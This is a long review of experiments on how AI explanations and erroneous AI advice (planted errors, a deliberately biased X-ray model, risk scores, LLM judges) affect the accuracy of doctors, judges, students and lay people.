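Palod and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning and the one-sided argument persuade people without informing them, but their figures are more favourable to explanations than that. People judged more answers correctly with every kind of explanation than with none, and false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. These differences could be due to chance, because the largest gap in accuracy is under seven percentage points, with about 200 judgements per group.

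Participants said that 83.0% of the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's full reasoning. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments after R1 answered, so they could not have been a record of how R1 did so.

### Sources and visible inconsistencies

Some features of an explanation may help people notice errors. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues report an experiment with general-knowledge questions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or the explanation was inconsistent.

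Readers can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject. For example, they can tell that something is wrong if an explanation calls a drug safe in pregnancy and later advises against it for a pregnant patient. Making an explanation read more smoothly could therefore do harm if the editing hides the contradiction but leaves the error.

Sources help in a different way, by giving the reader something outside the explanation to check. In the dermatology experiment, though, doctors often gave up correct answers when a cited passage appeared to support CORA's wrong one. The type of question may explain the difference. A source often states the answer to a general-knowledge question outright, but a doctor must still work out whether a guideline passage applies to the patient.

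### What could reconcile the results

The results may differ because readers could check the AI's reasoning against the material at hand in only some of the experiments. They could do so with the LSAT questions but not with a student's profile, because a student may still fail even when an explanation truthfully says that the student has failed no courses and missed only two days. The lay participants in the skin experiment had the photograph but not the training to judge what they saw in it.

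The visual puzzles do not fit this account, because they too contain everything needed to solve them. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers struggled to translate a verbal explanation into shapes and positions. Their puzzle experiment also used an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of ChatGPT-5, and its explanations supported only the option the model had chosen. Either difference could have mattered as much as the type of task.

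How hard the reader finds the question may matter as well. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants in the false-trust experiment said whether they could solve the problem themselves. Their accuracy in judging the AI's answer then varied as follows:

| Participant's own view | No explanation | Argument for | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 80.0% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
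| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Cannot solve it | 46.7% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

Explanations helped people who were unsure and may have hurt those who already knew the answer. The subgroups are small, but Palta and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they presented arguments about obvious facts. The benefit of an explanation to a professional might therefore depend on the case. An explanation could help a radiologist assess a rare tumour but hinder them with a simple fracture.

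Explanations should do less harm to trained readers if the ability to check them is what matters. Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, who had to name the disease in a photograph, a much harder task than the one given to lay people. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the AI's prediction alone raised accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with an LLM explanation raised it by 17.7. Chance could explain the difference. Xu and colleagues report that the doctors, unlike the lay participants, resisted the AI's errors when they read LLM explanations. The explanations therefore seem to have misled the doctors less than the lay participants, but they did not make the doctors more accurate than the prediction alone did.

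In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation, though the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.3 to 14.2 points. Part of this gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. If correct advice made a radiologist 60 points more likely to be right than incorrect advice did, the five extra points of AI accuracy would account for three of the 7.2.

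A third group of radiologists saw five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. They scored 9.7 points lower than the group that saw step-by-step reasoning, which is some evidence against the idea that people decide better when they see the alternatives. But GPT-4's first choice was right only 65% of the time in the list format, so the group may have scored lower because the advice was worse.

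The AI's accuracy also affects whether an explanation looks helpful. The table compares explained advice with the bare answer in the three experiments that provide both rates. For Palod and colleagues, the explanation is the one-sided argument. The last column gives the AI accuracy above which the explanation would produce more correct decisions, if people responded the same way.

| Experiment | Participants | AI right | Change in following rate | Change in recovery rate | Explanation helps above |
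|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | 80 students | 60% | +26.7 points | +20.0 points | Any accuracy |
| Palod and colleagues | 125 high-school graduates | 50% | +13.6 points | −3.8 points | 22% |
| Xu and colleagues, skin lesions | 623 lay people | 83% | +4.8 points | −6.5 points | 58% |

Many current tools exceed all of these accuracy thresholds, which favours explanations on average. But people may respond differently to a more accurate AI. The LSAT participants saw four errors in ten questions and had good reason to read critically. A pathologist who sees one error in 44 readings has much less reason to, so recovery rates at work could be lower than in the experiments.

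## Experiments with doctors

Only a few of the experiments that separate the effect of an AI's explanation from the effect of its advice have involved doctors. More experiments have tested whether wrong advice from an AI makes doctors decide worse. In most of them it did, though the size of the harm depends heavily on how well the doctors did without help and how often the AI was wrong.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

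The most direct test with an LLM took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. They could consult ordinary reference material and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the doctors, chosen at random, had access to ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

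Three doctors marked each answer against a rubric without knowing which group it came from. They judged whether the list of possible diagnoses was accurate, whether the participant had cited suitable evidence for and against each one, and how good the proposed next steps were. The researchers scored the participant's first-choice diagnosis separately. That score could be 18, 9 or 0 points, according to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, which reproduces the trial's registration.

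| | Error-free advice | Flawed advice | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model and are somewhat larger than the unadjusted gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points. Both sets of figures understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they average over six cases, only three of which contained an error. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered diagnostic reasoning scores by about 28 points per affected case. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% were unaffected, the loss among those who read a flawed recommendation was closer to 40 points.

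The training did not fully protect the doctors. It may still have helped, but there were no untrained doctors to compare them with. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a further remedy on 72 doctors trained in using AI.

Nobody in the Pakistani trial worked without AI either, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, not that it is worse than none. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* compares doctors with and without AI. Of 58 doctors trained in LLMs, those who could consult one scored 71.4% per case, and those with conventional resources scored 42.6%. Both groups took roughly ten minutes a case. If the cases and marking in the two trials were equally demanding, doctors whose advice was wrong half the time, who scored 73.3%, still did far better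 than doctors with no AI advice. That is a large assumption, because no one gave both groups the same cases. But the comparison is a reason not to read the 14-point loss as proof that the doctors should not have used ChatGPT.

### Would any wrong information do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial's result resembled the effect of any inaccurate information. This is a fair criticism of the term "automation bias". *Trust or Verify?*, in the AEA RCT Registry, says the trial aimed to measure how far doctors show that bias with ChatGPT. But every recommendation came from ChatGPT, so the trial can't show that the source mattered.

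The objection is less convincing as reassurance. A misprint in a textbook reaches thousands of readers, one of whom eventually reports it, but an LLM's mistake about one patient may reach only one doctor. If that doctor doesn't notice it, nobody else is likely to, even if the doctor's trust in the LLM was entirely ordinary.

AI can also look more harmful than it is, because a doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have reached it alone. Some cases mislead both people and software. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured this using mistakes the AI made by itself. Doctors saw the AI's suggested diagnosis in some consultations, while in others the AI ran in the background and showed them nothing.

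| | Consultations in which the AI was wrong | Doctor gave the AI's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion visible | 51 of 140 | 29 (56.9%) |
| Suggestion hidden | 47 of 120 | 19 (40.4%) |

The first row shows that doctors made more than half of the same errors as the AI, but the second row suggests that they would have made most of those errors anyway. The difference between the rows, about 16 points, is a better estimate of the AI's influence, though chance could explain it (p = 0.09). In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, both groups judged the same cases, so it provides stronger evidence that the advice itself caused the harm.

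Rodman and Zwaan have since argued, in a 2026 article summarised in *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, that a bias in an LLM's output doesn't automatically make the LLM defective. They say researchers should instead ask whether doctor and AI together do better than human reasoning alone. That is the right question for a hospital deciding whether to adopt a tool. A hospital that already has one also needs to know what its doctors will do when the tool is wrong, and experiments with planted errors are useful for finding that out.

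### A biased model that revealed its mistake

The best-known earlier experiment also tested whether an explanation could help doctors notice a bad model. Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states for *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in JAMA in 2023. The cases described patients with acute respiratory failure and included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

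The participants judged two cases alone, with an accuracy of 73.0%. They then judged six more with AI predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants also saw a heatmap of the X-ray regions behind each prediction. The table gives the change in accuracy from 73.0%.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
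|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biases, in which the model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted the bones, where low density is a sign of age, and left the lungs largely unmarked. This explanation was faithful because it showed what the model had used. Anyone who could read the heatmap could have seen the mistake, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

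The heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have had no effect or helped considerably, but even at the top of that range, clinicians using the biased model would have done about four points worse than when they worked alone. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A highlighted collarbone might mean that the model is worthless, or it might look like the untidy edge of an otherwise sensible heatmap, and clinicians can't tell which from the screen alone.

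The standard model raised accuracy much less than the biased model lowered it. On these figures, if a hospital's predictions came from a mixture of the two, predictions alone would raise average accuracy only if fewer than about 20% came from the biased model. With heatmaps, the threshold would be about 33%. The heatmaps look mildly useful in both rows of the table, but they weren't the safeguard that many had hoped for, including the US Food and Drug Administration, which had asked developers to make a model's logic visible so that clinicians could review it.

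Later work on images has had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added, but the gain from adding the heatmap could be due to chance. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.013), and that experienced dermatologists gained no more or less than others. Those explanations were meant to resemble a dermatologist's own, which may be why they helped when heatmaps had not. But the same doctors took part in both phases, so practice could account for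 part of the improvement.

### Labels that patients' recoveries contradicted

A doctor who uses a bad tool for months might be expected to recognise its faults by seeing whether patients recover. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 people who said they were practising doctors. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online survey platform, and checked their profession only by asking them.

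Each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half barely sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The drug actually had the same effect on both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

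| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled barely sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The doctors' choices helped to hide the error. With the working drug, the average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 patients in the "highly sensitive" group, and about 19 of the 30 would recover. In the other group, the doctor treated about 17, and about 14 would recover. The first group did better, as the AI had predicted, but only because more of its patients got the drug. If the second group had been treated at the same rate, about five more of its patients would have recovered.

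In the first experiment, it was perhaps reasonable for doctors to go on believing the labels. They could detect a problem with them only by comparing the recovery rates of treated patients in the two groups. With 27 and 17 such patients, those rates would differ by 10 percentage points or more about half the time by chance. A doctor who assumed that someone had validated the AI therefore had little reason to drop that assumption. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been sensible for doctors who knew nothing else about the disease.

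The doctors' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. The average doctor treated about 35 patients and left about 25 untreated, and treated and untreated patients recovered at the same rate. Chance could easily make a useless drug look 10 points better than no treatment, but not 50 or 60. Doctors who had given more doses also rated the drug more highly, particularly in the "barely sensitive" group. They seem to have counted the recoveries that followed treatment without considering how many untreated patients also recovered.

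In the first experiment, neither the doctors' general attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this AI's reliability predicted how far they followed the labels. A hospital therefore can't rely on a trust questionnaire to identify the staff who need watching. The result also supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu to some extent. The same team had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, without explicitly describing the classification as the work of an AI. In the newer experiments, the AI's labels were enough to influence the doctors even though it gave no reasons for them.

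### Doctors and laypeople compared

In the Columbia-led skin disease study, primary care doctors maintained their accuracy when the AI was wrong, while people without medical training did not. Xu and colleagues attributed the difference to expertise. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the lead author explains that an expert can test an explanation against what they already know, whereas a novice may treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence.

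The doctors' task was harder than the laypeople's, so the researchers also gave it to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that the harder task was not the only reason the doctors and laypeople differed.

The doctors' resilience is still less impressive than it sounds, because their accuracy could hardly fall. They worked without the patient's age or history, and only 11.5% of their first choices were right before they saw the AI's advice. A doctor who would have wrongly answered "psoriasis" but instead copied the AI's wrong answer, "Lyme disease", would have adopted an error without any drop in measured accuracy.

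In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even the most experienced radiologists lost almost half of their accuracy in reading mammograms when the AI's category was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports much larger losses for the others, from 79.7% correct to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 81.3% to 24.8% for those with moderate experience.

The skin study also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Some made a diagnosis before seeing it. Others saw it at once, gave an answer, and then reconsidered that answer with the advice hidden. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if all their correct answers came on cases that the AI also got right. Among doctors who read LLM explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. That was the largest increase for any type of explanation, and it fits the idea that seeing the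 AI's answer early anchors the doctor.

But the researchers divided 153 doctors among eight conditions, or about 19 in each, so 19 points amounts to three or four people. The definition is also crude, because each doctor saw only two or three wrong predictions, and at 11.5% accuracy a doctor who ignored the AI completely would get all of them wrong about three times in four. The order made no detectable difference to the doctors' final accuracy (−2.0 points, with a confidence interval from −9.1 to 5.0), and Everett and colleagues also found little difference in their trial of the two workflows. The preprint presents the finding as clear evidence for letting doctors decide first, but the published abstract, which Stanford University lists, uses the weaker wording "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

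The same imprecise definition affects another result. Deferential participants had been less accurate than the others before they saw any advice (65.8% against 72.5% among laypeople). In Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu concludes that those who could gain most from AI are often the easiest to lead astray. That may well be true, but the definition also counts participants as deferential when they miss the AI's errors without deferring, which weaker participants are more likely to do.

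One benefit of the LLM explanations was that doctors' confidence tracked their accuracy much better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49 against 0.08). This benefit remained when the AI was wrong. A doctor who is unsure when likely to be wrong can order a test or ask a specialist, but the experiment allowed neither.

### When deferring would raise accuracy

If an AI is much better than a doctor, the doctor will usually be right more often by deferring to it more, even though the discussion above treats deference as a fault. A study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, and announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), gives this argument its strongest numerical support so far. The study's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis.

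Park's Korean news report *의사보다 낫네* (2026) gives results for 304 of the hardest cases, which came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. Generalist doctors were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without. On emergency department cases, which were more typical, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%. According to *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese outlet ifeng, much of the improvement came from the underlying AI models rather than Microsoft's way of combining them. Other tools built on recent models may therefore share it.

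The comparison favours the AI in one respect, because specialists or whole teams normally handle cases this hard, and none took part. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. A study with real patients is under way at a Boston hospital. These limitations do not remove the 47-point gap, or the 33-point gap on the emergency cases, which generalists do see.

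To see what deference would do, suppose that a doctor is equally likely to be right whether or not the AI is right. In 100 cases of each kind, these would be the results:

| | Very hard cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30 | 38 |
| AI right, doctor wrong | 53 | 42 |
| AI wrong, doctor right | 6 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 11 | 11 |

A doctor who always adopted the AI's answer would gain 53 correct diagnoses in the hard cases and lose 6. The loss would be even smaller if doctors and AI tend to get the same cases wrong, as they did in the simulated consultations.

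Trying to catch the AI's errors can easily lead to more wrong diagnoses. A doctor who rejects one in 20 of its correct answers on the hard cases loses about four correct diagnoses per hundred cases, and must catch about a quarter of its 17 errors to make up for them. In the trial with 58 doctors trained to use LLMs, the LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who consulted it, so on average their own judgement lowered the score.

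The remaining risk falls on the six patients, or the nine in the emergency department, whom a doctor would have diagnosed correctly but who now get a wrong diagnosis. They are a minority, but the average result is no consolation to them. Their number also grows with the doctor's own skill, so uncritical deference does the most harm in the work that a doctor does well.

The argument for deferring also depends on the AI being as accurate on this patient as on the benchmark. In the JAMA experiment, the model was badly wrong about a particular kind of patient, and most of the damage came from clinicians failing to notice. In the skin study, the AI did better than people on subtle cases but struggled with atypical symptoms and unexpected features in the image. A doctor who has rightly learned to trust a system that is correct 83% of the time may trust it just as much in such cases.

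If doctors adopt nearly everything the AI suggests, a doctor using the AI is about as accurate as the AI alone, and the doctor's review adds little as a second check. That may be acceptable when the AI is excellent, if the hospital knows this and tests the system in some other way. It is dangerous when managers defend a mediocre tool by saying that a doctor reviews every case.

### What the vignettes leave out

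Errors were far more common in these experiments than in many real tools.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues, flawed-advice group | 3 of 6 cases | Planted |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 3 of 6 predictions from a biased model | Deliberate bias in the model |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms | Planted |
| Xu and colleagues, doctors | About 21% of cases | The AI's own, in a fixed proportion |

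The average harm depends on the proportion of recommendations that are wrong. If a wrong recommendation lowers doctors' performance by 28 points, as the Pakistani trial suggests, a tool that errs in one case in five would lower it by about six points on average compared with perfect advice, and one that errs in one case in 44 would lower it by less than one. But the loss per error could be larger with a tool that is nearly always right, if doctors then check less. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* reports some evidence against this, since the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect suggestions did not affect their willingness to accept later ones. Before the 40 mammograms, Dratsch and colleagues showed participants ten on which the AI's category was always right, to establish its credibility.

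The written cases also gave participants no patient to examine. A doctor on a ward who doubts a diagnosis can go back to the patient, repeat a blood test or wait a day, and these checks would expose some wrong advice. But the doctor may also have several other patients waiting, and so less time to check than a participant in an experiment, who has nothing else to do.

The experiments also left out colleagues. A pharmacist or a second radiologist may spot an error that the first doctor adopted from the AI. But they may also assume that the doctor has already checked, or consult the same AI and get the same wrong answer. The experiments don't show which happens more often.

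Finally, the experiments tested only a small number of errors. In Pakistan, the 22 doctors given flawed advice made 66 diagnoses in cases with a planted error, but they all saw the same three cases. Three errors are a small sample of the mistakes an LLM can make, and adding more doctors would not enlarge it. The experiments were also too brief to detect deskilling, which researchers have looked for in doctors who perform colonoscopies.

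## Experiments on legal decisions

Very few experiments test how sitting judges respond to wrong AI reasoning. No trial published in 2026 appears to have given judges written AI arguments with planted errors, as Qazi and colleagues did with doctors. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to different combinations of AI access and training, but did not vary whether the AI was right. Most other evidence comes from laypeople, law students, AI systems acting as judges, and courts that use risk scores. The students in the LSAT experiment made better decisions with explanations, but each of their questions had one right answer, unlike many questions that reach a judge.

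### What counts as a right answer

Competent judges can disagree on a question of law and both have good arguments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) treat a dissent in an appeal as a sign of such a question, because experts who heard the same arguments reached opposite conclusions. Moderators face a similar difficulty when deciding whether a post is illegal.

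A judge who departs from a clear precedent may not have made a mistake. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o decided a simulated war crimes case that human judges had already decided. The researchers varied how strong the precedent was and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. GPT-4o applied the precedent more faithfully than the judges did, and its decisions closely resembled those of students who had taken the same test. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports a later experiment in which a GPT model reached the legally correct outcome in every case, while judges did so 52% of the time.

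Adopting the model's answer would help where judges who decided differently had made an error, but would make outcomes worse where they had used their discretion sensibly. Nobody can calculate a following rate or a recovery rate without first settling which answers are right, and lawyers have disagreed about that for centuries.

A judge's decision includes the reasons as well as the outcome, so scoring only the accuracy of outcomes misses two problems. A ruling with the right outcome but bad reasons can mislead later courts that rely on it, whereas a patient who gets the right drug for the wrong reason still recovers. And if the judge adopted an AI rationale only after making up their mind, the losing side gets an inaccurate account of why it lost.

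### Simulated verdicts

Researchers can avoid the dispute over right answers by making the evidence one-sided. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) did this in two online experiments with laypeople, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants read witness statements that all suggested guilt or all suggested innocence, then rated how likely the defendant was to be guilty. A fictitious AI system also rated the likelihood of guilt as "high" or "low", without giving reasons. Half of the participants saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it before giving their own judgement. The others judged the case first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it.

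In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain each judged three cases, and the AI was wrong about the last one.

| | AI rating first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: own judgement right | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| AI wrong: right with its rating on screen | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| AI right: own judgement right in both cases | 63.2% | 35.1% |

The top row is weaker evidence for making people judge first than it looks, because the people who scored 66.2% had not yet seen the AI's rating. The gap between the groups therefore measures the effect of wrong advice against no advice. Once the people who judged first saw the rating, their accuracy fell to 43.2%, which was not reliably better than the other group's 34.2%, so judging first did little to protect their final judgement.

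Few people adopted the AI's mistake. Of the 150, 58 gave the right rating despite seeing the AI's wrong one and 25 agreed with the AI, so the other 67 must have chosen the remaining option, "medium". The wrong advice seems to have made many people unsure rather than persuading them. Criminal courts should acquit when in doubt, so such uncertainty would mostly help guilty defendants.

The bottom row of the table shows the benefit of seeing correct advice. Assuming each person's two answers were independent, people who saw the AI's rating first were right about 79% of the time when the rating was correct, compared with about 59% for people who hadn't seen it. Averaged over all three cases, accuracy was about 65% with the advice and 62% without it. Seeing the AI's rating first did not reduce overall accuracy in this experiment, although it reduced accuracy a lot in the case the AI got wrong.

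The benefit disappeared in the second experiment, in which 260 Spanish speakers, mostly from Mexico and Spain, rated the guilt of nine defendants from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong about three of them. People who had seen its wrong rating gave defendants whom the witnesses cleared an average of 28.2, compared with 18.1 from people who had not seen it. For defendants whom the witnesses incriminated, the averages were 70.8 and 79.8. Correct ratings made no reliable difference, perhaps because Agudo and colleagues had removed the more ambiguous statements and people needed no help. Judging first again failed to protect the final decision. With the AI's rating on screen, 31.3% of those who had judged first were right about all three defendants the AI got wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others.

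Only 12 participants in the first experiment had worked or studied in the field of justice. Judges have far more practice weighing testimony, but this may not protect them from anchoring. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites experiments in which professional judges were also susceptible to it.

### Law students reading case files

Two experiments with law students found more favourable results for AI that helps people read legal documents. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 law students to find particular passages in a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, and to judge the complaint's quality. Each student saw AI highlighting in the text, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither.

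Highlighting cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. The summary alone changed neither speed nor quality, and students who had both were faster than those without AI but slower than those with only highlighting. Highlighting shows readers where the relevant words are, which a one-sentence summary doesn't do. These averages are reassuring, but they don't measure what readers miss when the software fails to highlight an important passage.

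How the software chooses the highlights may also matter. Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier test in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. Highlights based on the weights the model gave each word reduced the average time from 148 to 83 seconds. Highlights of words that appeared in both the complaint and the finished summary saved no time. This hints that more faithful highlights are more useful, but two people are too few to establish it.

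The other experiment is the best evidence so far that written AI explanations can improve a legal decision. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in which the defendant never responded. The court must still check that the claim meets the legal requirements, and the court's research attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes per case. Worledge and colleagues examined 188 such claims that the court had granted and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether.

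The Default Assistant is a tool that extracts quotations from the case file and confirms that they appear there before an LLM writes a recommendation and an explanation that cites them. In a simulated review with 66 law students, those who had the tool were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. The questions were narrow, such as whether the amount requested exceeded the amount in the original complaint, and a quotation can settle these more easily than it can settle a diagnosis.

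An earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, gives the share of defects that students caught:

| Requirement | Defects | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 35 | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address | 24 | 75% | 67% |
| Request matches complaint | 19 | 58% | 95% |
| Balance owed | 17 | 82% | 76% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 9 | 56% | 56% |

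The two declines total three defects, so they may be due to chance. Including one defect of another type, students caught about 81 of 105 defects without the tool and 87 with it. Most of the gain in accuracy came from students rejecting fewer valid claims, which mainly benefits the companies collecting the debts. The balance could differ in the real court, which rejected none of a sample of 100 requests on these grounds, although six had serious defects.

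The students did not just copy the tool. For example, they got the last payment date right 88% of the time with its help, compared with 86% for the tool alone and 78% for students without it. But they used it for only a few hours, so the experiment could not test long-term reliance.

### Real judges and risk scores

Sitting judges have received algorithmic advice for years, mostly as risk scores. The Public Safety Assessment, an American tool for pretrial decisions, uses nine factors to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on such tools and found no sign that judges rely on them too much.

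The best evidence is a field experiment covering 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, which randomly determined whether judges received the assessment. Judges who had it followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. Even the 70% overstates the assessment's influence, because judges would often have made the same decision anyway. In Virginia, where judges received risk scores at sentencing, the effect of the scores weakened over time, whereas it should have grown if judges had gradually stopped thinking for themselves.

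But judges who depart from a risk score do not always make good decisions. Virginia's judges departed from the recommendations in ways that led to longer sentences for black defendants. In another study, of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. A simulation of bail decisions suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. The judges in these studies may have relied on algorithms too little.

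Agudo and colleagues report that prison officials in Catalonia, by contrast, disagree with RisCanvi, a tool that rates inmates' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Disagreeing takes extra effort there, because a second person must approve any change to the rating. These figures are a reason not to assume that everyone in the justice system will be as independent as American judges, though they don't prove that officials accept bad ratings, since most inmates may be easy to classify.

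Those judges may also respond differently to a written argument than to a score. A score is based on a few recorded facts, such as age and criminal history, so a judge who has noticed real remorse has an obvious reason to depart from it. An LLM that has read the whole file can mention the remorse and explain why it should not matter. Unlike a score, its rationale also gives the judge reasons to adopt. However, an argument is easier to test than a bare number, because the judge can check it against the file and the law. The field studies in the review cannot show which effect is stronger because they concern only scores.

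Public disapproval is unlikely to reveal when a judge merely approves the AI's recommendation. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to rate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People generally see decisions by an algorithm as less fair than those by a human. That gap disappeared overall when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was minimal.

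### AI judges and skilled advocates

An AI rationale can also depend on how well each side argued, which a judge reading it would not think to check. Suttle and Lillis tested this with 15 appeals on which the real judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four LLM advocates wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. The researchers then gave pairs of opposing arguments to 20 AI judges, which were LLMs in various settings, and asked each to pick a winner.

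Each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, so if the arguments made no difference, each should have won about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from that with

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of cases that two advocates won against each other and *n* is the number of cases. The result is 0 if they won equally often and 0.5 if one always won. Adding 0.5 gives the stronger advocate's win rate. Across all pairs of advocates, that rate averaged between 58% and 71%, depending on the AI judge.

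The researchers also repeated some cases with the two sides in reverse order, which has no legal significance. The table gives results for four of the AI judges.

| AI judge | Stronger advocate's win rate in the most unequal pairing | Verdicts that changed when the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% |

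More than half of GPT-5 nano's verdicts depended on which side came first. It probably looks the most independent in the middle column only because it was bad at telling strong arguments from weak ones. The larger models were more stable. All of these models date from 2025, so newer ones may be more stable still.

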